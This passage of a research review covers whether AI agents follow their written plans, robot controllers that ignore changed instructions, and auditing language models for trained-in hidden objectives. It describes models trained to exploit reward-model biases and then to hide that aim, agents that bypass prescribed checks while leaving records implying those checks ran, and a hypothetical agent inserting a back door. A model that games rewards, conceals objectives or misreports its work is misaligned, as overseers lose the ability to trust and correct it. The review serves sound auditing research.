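A plan may also lose influence as the transcript grows. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, replayed household tasks with and without the exchange in which an agent had written its plan, and compared the model's internal states just before each action. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average difference fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. For Qwen3-32B, it grew over time. A smaller difference doesn't show that the plan's information is lost, since the model's later messages may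 repeat parts of it. In a separate test, Llama completed 56.7% of tasks with its full history and 22.0% when the scaffold discarded older messages. When the scaffold kept the plan but discarded the other older messages, Llama completed 20.7%, so the agent evidently needed more of its history than the plan.

### Doing what the plan lists anyway

Since Devstral-small goes through most of the phases unprompted, a high compliance score is weak evidence that the plan is guiding it. Removing the plan to check its influence can make that influence look smaller than it is.

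Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave customer-service agents two records to look up, in cases where either order was acceptable. The plan almost completely determined which record GPT-5.6 Luna read first. Luna read record A first 90.9% of the time with a plan to do so, but only 0.3% of the time with a plan to read record B first. Comparing the plan for A with no plan hides this effect, because Luna read A first 84.9% of the time even without a plan. In a follow-up, reversing the order in which the records were listed cut how often Luna chose A without a plan from 96.7% to zero.

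Plans had less control in SWE-agent. When Liu and colleagues changed the plan so that bug reproduction came after the patch, Devstral-small still reproduced bugs first. Li and colleagues measured a single choice between two harmless lookups, whereas Devstral-small had a habit from training and some reason to keep it, because reproducing a bug helps to locate it. An overseer can probably rely more on a plan when it settles a choice the model would otherwise make arbitrarily.

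### Plans that the agent declares itself

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* that agents often departed from plans they had written themselves. They had models choose a type of plan, write one for the task and then carry it out in an ordinary loop of reasoning, acting and observing. A program checked whether the actions matched every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The share of runs that passed ranged from 12.1%, for Gemma-4-26B repairing software, to 67.9%, for DeepSeek-V4 on website tasks.

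| Model and benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 68.7% | 64.1% | 45.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, WebArena | 42.2% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld (household tasks) | 21.5% | 49.6% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B, SWE-bench (software) | 12.1% | 13.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 0% |

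Agents will inevitably complete fewer long plans than short ones, because missing one step counts as failing the plan. If an agent had a 0.9 probability of carrying out each step, independently of the others, it would complete 59% of five-step plans and 35% of ten-step plans. DeepSeek-V4's decline on WebArena, for plans of up to ten steps, is about what we would expect if every step had the same independent chance of being carried out. Gemma's decline on ALFWorld is much steeper. Based on its per-step rate for four- and five-step plans, we would expect it to complete about 36% of plans with six or seven steps, but it completed under 5%.

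These percentages are rough, since people often disagree about whether an agent has followed a plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71, which is only modestly better than chance, and the program agreed with each of them about as well. In one run that could reasonably be judged either way, the plan was to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, and then do the same with a second pillow. The agent tried to pick up both pillows at once, put one on the sofa, and went back for the other.

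An overseer also could not use the quality of the plans to identify which runs would succeed. Another model rated the plans from 0 to 3 for quality, without seeing the results. DeepSeek-V4's plans for the ordinary loop on ALFWorld averaged 2.84, but the agent completed only 48% of the tasks. In every condition tested on ALFWorld, the correlation between rating and success was 0.18 or less.

### Code that enforces the plan

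Oota and colleagues propose to let the code control the order of work. The model first declares which of four types of plan suits the task, and a router, a fixed rule in the scaffold, passes the task to a program written for that type:

- *Predefined*: the program goes through a fixed list of steps without changing it.
- *Sequential*: it runs one step, then has the model revise the rest.
- *Hierarchical*: it divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers.
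- *Search*: it tries up to four rival plans, each from a fresh start, and a model picks the best attempt.

The headline result is a rise in DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92. However, the 0.92 comes from using search on every task, whatever the model had declared. When the router followed the model's own choice, the rate was 0.72:

| DeepSeek-V4's success rate | Plan as text only | Declared type, enforced | Best single type, enforced on every task |
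|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.92 (search) |
| SWE-bench | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.44 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 (search) |

Search also gets several attempts at each task. To test how much of its advantage comes from this, the researchers gave an agent without a plan three attempts and had the same kind of judge pick one. This raised the agent's success rate on ALFWorld from 0.44 to only 0.53, so most of search's advantage there must come from something else. However, an agent that can easily start over in a simulated kitchen often cannot do so after an action such as sending an email.

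The models were poor at choosing a type, and shuffling their choices among the tasks would have worked about as well. Enforcement also guarantees only the order of the steps, not that the agent completes them. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 finished about 30% of the steps in its predefined plans before it ran out of turns.

A stricter arrangement hides the later steps from the model. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested this on business procedures, such as checking a company's identity, in 15,475 trials with four models. In one condition, the system prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server released one step at a time and waited for the model to report that it had finished. Depending on the model, agents called at least half of the required tools in 76–95% of runs in the first condition and 95–99% in the second. The three more capable models answered correctly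 less often when given one step at a time, by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points, perhaps because they could no longer look ahead or correct a mistake in the procedure.

Requiring at least half of the expected tools is a lenient standard. When the researchers required all of them, two of the capable models did slightly worse with the server than with the full text. The server controls when the model sees each step, but it relies on the model to report when a step is complete.

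Other designs leave more of the control to conventional code. *RunAgent* (2026) executes plans written in English, but its own code interprets the keywords for branching and repetition. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that no prompt can guarantee that a model follows a rule, such as running a check before every write, so the surrounding code should control the workflow and call the model only for steps that need judgement. An overseer could learn the order of events in such a system by reading the code, as with a BDI plan.

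### When leaving the plan makes sense

An overseer who cares about the goal may not need to worry when an agent departs from its written plan. Plans rest on guesses about the situation, and a competent agent revises them when the guesses prove wrong. Skipping the reproduction test for an obvious bug, as GPT-5 mini often did, may be good judgement. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial.

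*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) supports this. Its agents could revise their plans once, after exploring a website. The revised plans were less like human experts' plans than the originals were, but the agents completed substantially more tasks with them.

The same experiments suggest that many departures from plans happened because the agent could not do what the plan required. Even with plans based on experts' annotations, GPT-5 nano completed every step of only 38.5% of them. It often repeated failed actions or followed links that did not exist. In one of the ALFWorld runs, an agent planned to heat a tomato and throw it away. It found the tomato and took it to the microwave, but spent the rest of the run opening, closing and examining things. There is no sign that it had switched to a different goal.

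The reply is weakest where the procedure is part of what the operator wants. In Schabert and Peters's company identity checks, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that had bypassed the prescribed checks. These agents achieved the goal with less work if it was only to label each company correctly. But a correct guess does not establish that a company is what it claims to be, and if that was the goal, the agents failed to achieve it and left the operator with records suggesting that the checks had taken place. Whether bypassing the checks was sensible therefore depends on a goal that the operator may have expressed only through the procedure.

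### What compliance leaves open about the goal

An agent could read the relevant files, reproduce a bug, fix it while adding a back door, and run tests that never touch the back door. Its compliance score would be 1, because the phases describe kinds of work, and the same work can serve many goals.

A low score is just as ambiguous. Liu and colleagues found that agents fixed some bugs only without the plan. With the plan, the agents wrote faulty reproduction tests and kept changing the code, trying in vain to pass them. Without it, they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They may have understood the bug well enough not to need a test, or remembered the published fix from training. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by altering the project so that the published fix no longer works.

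Varying SWE-agent's plan while keeping the instruction to fix the bug amounts to a plan replacement test. The results show that the plan affects how well an agent pursues that goal. They don't show whether an agent would still pursue it if the plan led to a different outcome, because every variation was a plan for repairing software. A test equivalent to giving the parcel robot `go(0,0)` would keep the instruction to fix the bug but add a final step to the plan that restores the faulty code. An agent that skipped this step would get a lower compliance score but provide better evidence that it was trying to fix the bug.

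## Robot controllers that register an instruction without following it

In a robot run by a neural network, the written goal competes with what the cameras show, rather than with other text as in the trading simulation. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start with a network that can already relate images to text and train it further on demonstrations of a robot arm doing each task. Many designs add an action expert, a second network that turns the first one's output into a short series of movements. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence used in most of the experiments below, produces 50 movements at a time.

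The instruction is an explicit goal slot, so an experimenter can run the slot replacement test by changing the sentence. Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in four groups of ten. In three groups, including one called Object, each scene has one task. In the Goal group, all ten tasks share a scene, so the same bowl may have to go in the drawer or on the stove, depending on the instruction.

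### Replacing the instruction

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction about the salad dressing with strings such as "xxx". The robot arm still went for the salad dressing, with nearly the same movements as before. This was one illustrative task. Nonsense also gives the robot no alternative task, so continuing with the usual one might be a sensible guess.

A request for a different object is a better test. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. In the simulated scenes, the training data included every one of these objects, so unfamiliarity with the object is an unlikely explanation for failure. The arm still nearly always went for the object that the original instruction had named:

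| Model | Setting | Went for the newly requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found a less extreme version of this with a wider range of new instructions. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the scene's usual object in 65.6%. In one group of tasks, the researchers then removed the usual object and kept the new instructions. Across three models, the average rate of touching the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. The models could therefore often do what the new instruction asked, but the presence of the usual object made them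 less likely to do it.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) put "do not" in front of the task. π0.5 completed the forbidden task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction. The difference is only three trials, but the negation didn't stop the arm. π0.5 may still respond to some of the language, because the sentence still names the task, and a controller that responded to "soup" and "basket" but not to "do not" would behave the same way.

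### Taking the instruction away

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model without instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated household tasks, while a model trained with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time. The first model had no instructions to ignore, so this result is about the tasks, which a robot can do almost as well using only what it sees. On LIBERO's Object group, the model without instructions scored 99.6% and the other model scored 98.8%. On the Goal group, the model without instructions scored 9.8%, about what a robot would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random and doing it well, while the other model scored 97.4%.

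Removing the instruction from a model that was trained with one gives more varied results. Grant and colleagues measured success with the correct instruction and with an empty one:

| Model | Object, correct | Object, empty | Goal, correct | Goal, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
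| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | – | – |

These models clearly respond to language. The instruction matters most when the scene doesn't determine the task, as in the Goal group. But SmolVLA failed completely without an instruction even where the scene had only one task. It also failed in all 12 trials with an empty, one-token or irrelevant prompt.

π0.5 needs an instruction on the Object tasks, yet it reaches for the wrong object when the instruction changes. The results of Jiang and colleagues suggest why. Replacing the nouns in the instruction with random ones lowered π0.5's success at the original Object tasks only from 98.2% to 96.6%, while an unrelated sentence lowered it to 64.9%. It seems that a command of a familiar form starts the arm moving, and the scene then largely determines where it goes. Grant and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about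 π0.5. In 460 runs, changing the object's name had no statistically significant effect on where the arm ended up.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) requested a different object from the usual one in five familiar scenes and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three models, including SmolVLA, moved the gripper to where the scene's usual task begins. For π0, π0-FAST and (mostly) π0.5, the instruction determined the destination, but the gripper went to where the requested object had stood during training, whatever was there now.

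This is hard to reconcile with the 86.5% of trials in which π0.5 went for the original object. Perhaps the original object now stands where the newly requested object stood in training. An arm heading for the requested object's old position would then pick up the original object.

The controller in this case resembles an AgentSpeak robot with fixed coordinates in its plan:

`+!pick_up(butter) : true <- go(3,4); grasp.`

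The label selects the routine, but the routine reaches the butter only if the butter is at (3,4). *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) calls the general pattern "instruction-action binding". Such a controller responds to the wording and tracks what it sees, but does not combine the two when choosing an action.

### Reading the instruction from inside the network

An overseer might hope to find out more by looking inside the network. As it processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple test of what someone could learn from them. Researchers record the activations h under many different instructions and fit a set of weights w<sub>k</sub> and a constant b<sub>k</sub> for each possible answer k. The probe's answer is the k with the highest score,

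w<sub>k</sub> · h + b<sub>k</sub>.

If a probe answers correctly for recordings it was not fitted on, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

Grant and colleagues report that probes on the late layers of each language-using model identified the type of prompt (correct, empty, negated and so on) with over 99% accuracy. Jiang and colleagues kept the scene fixed and changed only the requested object, so the probes couldn't infer it from the image. The probes still identified the requested object almost perfectly in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the same two models whose arms kept reaching for the old object.

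High probe accuracy shows what a researcher can extract from the network, which may differ from what the network uses. If the parcel robot kept a log of every goal it received, anyone could recover its current goal from the log with perfect accuracy, even if the log had no connection to the motors. Jiang and colleagues' probes also read the network at the positions where it processes the instruction's words, so it would be surprising if they could not recover the object's name.

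Activation patching tests for use by intervening. The researchers run the network once with the original instruction and save its activations. They run it again with an altered instruction, but at one layer they put the saved activations back. If M is some measure of the output, then

effect of layer ℓ = M(altered run with layer ℓ restored) − M(altered run).

A large effect means that what this layer carries about the instruction makes a difference to the output.

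In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) applied this approach to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. Both models reacted strongly when the instruction was empty or its directions were reversed, for example from "left" to "right", but weakly when it named an object that wasn't in the scene. For GR00T, naming an absent object had about as little effect as substituting a synonym.

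Most of these measurements come from an approximation to patching that takes less computation. On selected layers, its results were compared with those of patching itself. The correlation was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, where the two methods gave effects of opposite sign for reversed directions. The pattern for GR00T is therefore better supported.

M here was the error in the predicted movement, measured against the original demonstration, and no arm carried out the predictions. The study shows that the instruction influences the predicted movement, but not that the arm would go where instructed. This is compatible with Grant and colleagues' results, because an instruction can change the details of a movement without changing which task the robot completes.

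### Represented, used and outweighed

Jiang and colleagues call the mismatch between what a controller encodes and what it does a "representation-to-control grounding gap". They found some clues to why it arises, though they say none of them establishes a cause. On LIBERO, the instruction accounted for only about a quarter of the measured input to π0.5's action expert. In one example, the words "BBQ sauce" directed the network's attention to the tomato sauce, which the arm then picked up.

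Grant and colleagues showed that the represented goal can control the arm when nothing competes with it. When they replaced the instruction with filler words in a scene that allowed several tasks, π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 runs. They then calculated a fixed pattern from runs with the true instruction and added it to the activations of one early layer. Success rose to 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 for a random pattern of the same size. This experiment supplied a missing goal, so it doesn't show whether such an edit could override an instruction to do something else.

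The activations closer to the motors look less like a goal. When the researchers copied the action expert's activations from one task into a run of another, π0.5 followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 runs. They repeated this on a real arm after moving the first task's object by 10–15 cm. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper even if nothing was there.

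The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to explaining why a represented goal loses. They swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction the same. In π0.5, the instruction can affect movement by two routes. One runs through the image, where the object's name helps to pick out the object. The other goes directly from the words to the movements. The researchers blocked each route in turn and counted how often the gripper reached the moved object:

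| Route blocked in π0.5 | Reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

Blocking the image route changed π0.5's results, so the model did more than register where the object was. That route accounts for all its successes in reaching the moved object, but the direct route usually outweighs it and pulls the arm back to the object's old place. When the object hadn't moved, π0.5 reached it in 199 of 200 runs even with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same spot in that case, so an ordinary success rate would not reveal the conflict. π0's arm never reached the moved object with either route blocked. Its attention also did not follow the object to its new position, so π0 may simply have been unable to find the object.

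An overseer who sees only that the arm went to the wrong place can't tell these cases apart, although they need different repairs. For π0.5, the repair was to strengthen the image route and suppress the direct one, without retraining. On a larger set of trials, this raised the rate of reaching the moved object from 22.0% to 52.6%. The same change could hardly help a model that did not encode the object's location.

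### Why training leaves the instruction with little to do

Lian and colleagues trace the problem to how people collect robot data. An operator usually performs the same task many times in the same scene, so a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet". Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The information that the instruction and the action share, once the image is known, is

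I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

where H(ℓ | v) is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction for someone who has seen the image. If each scene has one task, this is zero, and the instruction can add nothing. If ten tasks are equally common in a scene, as in the Goal group, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. That fits the finding that deleting the instruction does most damage there.

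*APT* (2026) derives what this means for training, which works by reducing a measure of error called the loss. If H(ℓ | v) is at most ε, then the lowest losses achievable with and without the instruction satisfy

L<sub>with</sub> ≤ L<sub>without</sub> ≤ L<sub>with</sub> + ε.

When ε is small, a model loses very little by ignoring the instruction, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will ignore it. The further argument is that training tends towards the simpler solution, which uses only the image. But SmolVLA fails completely without an instruction, which shows that training can still leave a model dependent on a sentence that carries no extra information.

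The instruction can also make the scene redundant. If "pick up the butter" always goes with the same movement in the training demonstrations, a model can learn the movement and never learn to look for the butter. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* proposes adding demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for different actions in different scenes.

The training data also favours images over instructions. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *LA4VLA* that one demonstration may contain thousands of images but usually only one instruction. They trained a model on short movements in a stated direction. It moved in the stated direction in 98% of cases when the image matched the instruction. When the image came from a movement in the opposite direction, it did so in only 35% of cases, less than the 50% that guessing would give.

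The best evidence that the training text matters comes from an experiment that changed little else. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied instructions about how to do a task, such as where to grip a carrot. Existing models did no better with a correction than with a retry, and reversing the correction's content made no clear difference. The researchers then relabeled the same demonstrations, describing each segment of movement instead of using one sentence for the whole task. After training on these descriptions, the models moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of cases, up from about 53%. However, their task success did not consistently improve, and they still failed on harder instructions about how to do a task.

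### What carries over to agents that work in text

The percentages don't carry over to language models. A LIBERO controller learns a few dozen tasks, most of them in their own scenes, so it can usually identify the task without the instruction. A language model is trained on a very wide range of requests, and the same document may come with a request to summarise it, translate it or find its mistakes, so the model usually needs the instruction. Several models in the goal-reversal experiment switched to the new goal at once. Language models also handle "do not" much better than π0.5 did, and a text agent has no separate image channel for researchers to block.

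The difference between representing a goal and using it does apply to language models. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly recited a goal it had stopped pursuing, the recital, like a probe result, showed that the goal was available to the model but not that the goal was controlling its behavior. The same caution applies to using probes to audit a model for objectives it acquired in training.

The argument about redundancy also applies wherever training is narrow enough. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent only on projects that contain a bug, always with the instruction to fix it. The agent can infer the task from the files alone, so it has little reason to rely on the instruction. An agent that ignored the instruction would score as well on these projects as one that read it, but would do worse if given a project with an obvious bug and asked only to write the documentation.

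## Objectives trained into a model that its prompt does not state

The coding agent in the last example would keep fixing bugs because of its training, whatever instructions its prompt contained. Researchers have deliberately trained such aims into models to test whether an auditor can find an aim that the researchers already know is there.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third gets more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Every version gets a system prompt telling it that it is PRISM-4 from Nexus Research, both fictitious. This is a plan replacement test, because the prompt stays fixed while the weights change. The prompt sets no goal and doesn't describe how PRISM-4 behaves,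 so none of these models disobeys it, but an overseer who read it couldn't tell which of the 14 behaviours to expect.

The researchers trained half of the models on conversations in which another model, playing PRISM-4, displayed the behaviours. They trained the other half on documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. The documents contained no demonstrations, but models trained on them behaved as described when told that they were PRISM-4.

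### A model trained to please its graders

An earlier experiment at Anthropic, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), trained something closer to a goal into a model. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, as a substitute for human judgement. It may give high scores to things people don't want. Marks and colleagues made up 52 such biases and trained a language model to exploit them. The model adds chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, puts country populations in brackets, recommends films and encourages users to vote.

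Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B. They followed the same three stages, with simpler methods in the second:

1. The model trains on synthetic documents that describe the 52 biases. This gives it beliefs about what reward models like.
2. It learns to act on these beliefs. The researchers show it pairs of answers, one exploiting more biases than the other, and adjust the weights to make that answer more likely. These pairs cover 46 of the biases and leave out five.
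3. It learns not to reveal the objective. An automated interrogator extracts confessions, and further training makes the model prefer answers that conceal it.

The five omitted biases are the best evidence that the model acquired an objective. After the second stage it exploited these more often too, although no training pair had rewarded it for doing so. A general tendency to do whatever reward models are supposed to like would explain this, but forty-six separate habits would not. A version that only imitated high-scoring answers did not generalise to the omitted biases, so whether the same documents produce this result depends on the training method.

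Before the third stage, when a user asked why the model had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds, it explained that this came from biases in the reward models used to train it. After the third stage, it called the odds "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". In another sample conversation, the assistant denied having any hidden agenda, but the same reply mentioned that July has 31.0 days. Adding unnecessary decimal places is one of the biases, so the reply contained a clue to the objective the assistant denied.

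### How auditors found the objective

Marks and colleagues asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the original model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model in unusual ways, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into components that people can try to interpret. One failure is little evidence about what a team with only chat access can do, but it suggests that the extra access mattered.

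The model had learned to conceal its objective when speaking as the assistant, so some of the unusual prompts had it write the user's next message or continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. In the original model, the first technique revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. They almost never worked on the replica after its concealment training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found one internal component that was active both when the replica exploited a bias and when it processed the documents describing the biases, though the component also responds to unrelated material such as chemistry terms. They did not run an auditing game on the replica, so they could not say whether the component would have led an auditor to the objective.

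Later researchers automated the search. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator solved the original game in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many parallel investigators raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were again key. Anthropic had used this game to develop the investigator, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

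Two methods from 2026 add extra weights to the model under investigation. One of them, *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), trained a second, "honest" persona that reviews the model's answers with access to the model's internal states. It reached 96% accuracy on a Llama version of the Marks model, but judging whether an answer is suspect is easier than working out the model's objective with no hints.

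Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used hundreds of models with known behaviours to train one small set of additional weights that makes each model describe its own behaviour. With these weights attached, the replica described 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without them. Its descriptions never included the aim of pleasing reward models, so an auditor would still have had to infer that aim from separate biases, such as those involving chocolate and decimal places.

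### Success rates on 56 models

AuditBench allows a comparison of auditing tools across many models. Its investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it knows that each target has a planted behaviour. After each investigation it makes ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. These are some of the average success rates over all 56 models:

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
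|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many samples of the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many replies whose opening words the tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the middle three rows, another model generated a wide range of inputs for the investigator. Without these inputs, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat. Steering for honesty made things worse, partly because steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

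Success depended about as much on how a model had acquired its behaviour as on the tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had weaker concealment training. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger concealment training, and in that group nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than chat alone. This matters for real audits because an objective that emerges by accident in ordinary training may not come with documents describing it.

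The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with introspection adapters. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best method, but AuditBench's own figure of 58.0% for raw text makes the improvement look very small. The adapters also tend to report behaviours from their own training when applied to models that don't have them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested them on seven other planted behaviours and found that the rate of correct reports ranged from 0.00 to 1.00. Where the adapters failed, over 95% of the reports described a wrong behaviour. Training a separate adapter for each model on that model's own fine-tuning data produced some correct reports for all seven behaviours, but an auditor often won't have that data.

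An auditing test must include normal models to measure how often the auditor would wrongly accuse one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three saboteurs and two benign models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which presumably made the task easier.

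### Models that can describe their training

These experiments needed concealment training because many of the models would otherwise have revealed their trained objectives. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) had studied whether models can describe behaviours they were trained on. Models were fine-tuned on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it, then asked about themselves with none of the examples in the prompt. The models learned to prefer gambles to guaranteed rewards in one setting, to write insecure code in another, and in the third to manipulate a user into saying a certain word, such as "ring", without saying it themselves.

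Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three experiments with open-weight models. These are the shares of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour, after training that could alter every layer:

| Trained behaviour | Model | Correct self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Gemma-2-9B | 100% |
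| Writing insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | 68% |

Many of the questions needed only a one-word answer, such as "risk" or "safety", and adding a single fixed pattern to the activations of an untrained model produced nearly the same answers. The first two rows can therefore be explained without assuming that the model knows anything about its own choices. If training pushes everything the model writes towards risk, the model will both choose the gamble and answer "risk". This explanation works less well for the third setting, where the model has to identify a word it has learned to avoid saying. But the patterns for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, so there is no sign that a general capacity for self-knowledge produced both results.

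Models are also poor at describing when a trained behaviour will occur. According to *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that models which misbehaved only after a certain trigger could not name it. This is probably because learning to misbehave after a trigger does not teach a model to infer the trigger from the misbehaviour.

A later experiment tested whether a model's self-descriptions still match its behaviour after that behaviour changes twice. Training on a narrow set of bad answers can make a model harmful in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, induced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1 by training them on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to reverse it by training them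 on good examples. Across 15 versions of the models, the correlation between measured and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79.

However, the models' self-ratings recovered more fully than their behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the wrong trivia answers raised average harmfulness from 0.07 to 0.71, and the correct ones lowered it only to 0.43. The self-ratings rose to 0.62 and fell back to 0.14. Someone who relied on the ratings would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

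### Where self-descriptions fail

With other training data, a model's description of itself can fail to match its behavior. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained separate copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned AI in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned AI every time, even though they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 65%, 97% and 92% of the test questions, respectively.

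When shown one of its own harmful answers next to an alternative, the insecure-code model also picked its own only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers. The researchers point out that even the accurate self-reports may not come from self-knowledge, since a model that has taken on a malicious character can call itself malicious because that is what such a character would say.

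In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) examined ordinary tendencies that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. They tested six smaller models and three frontier ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on nine evaluations. For example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, across many academic subjects, and asked the model to predict its rate for each subject. The correlation between the predicted and measured rates was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did.

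These results conflict less with those of Betley and colleagues than they seem to, because Betley and colleagues asked about one strong and unusual disposition, while Blandfort and Pawar asked which situations bring out a mild and common one. A person might know that they are a gambler without being able to say which casino games tempt them most. To predict what an agent will do in a particular case, an overseer needs to know which situations bring out the disposition.

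Training may somewhat improve models' ability to predict their own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the gains were narrow, and the training changed the behaviour the models were supposed to predict.

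### One character or any goal

Hidden objectives raise the question of how a written goal affects an ordinary model. On one interpretation, training gives the model a fixed character, and the goal in the prompt is one of several influences on how that character acts. The Marks model fits this description because it still writes the recipe the user asked for, but includes chocolate. On the other interpretation, the model has no lasting aims and adopts whatever goal it is given.

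The way researchers build these models favours the second reading. To make training data for introspection adapters, Shenoy and colleagues mostly described a behaviour in a system prompt and recorded the results. Instructions alone could make one unmodified model downplay fire risks, bring up tidal pools in any context or always choose the cheapest house. The model didn't always comply, so they discarded outputs that failed to show the behaviour. The goal-reversal experiment also supports this reading, since several models switched from profits to emissions as soon as the prompt changed.

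However, a persona that comes from a system prompt is easier to dislodge than one trained into the weights. *Open Character Training* (2025) compares the two by telling models to break character. The prompted models often lapsed into the style of a generic helpful assistant, while the trained ones were more likely to keep their persona. The generic assistant is itself a product of training, so the prompt seems to have hidden that character without removing it.

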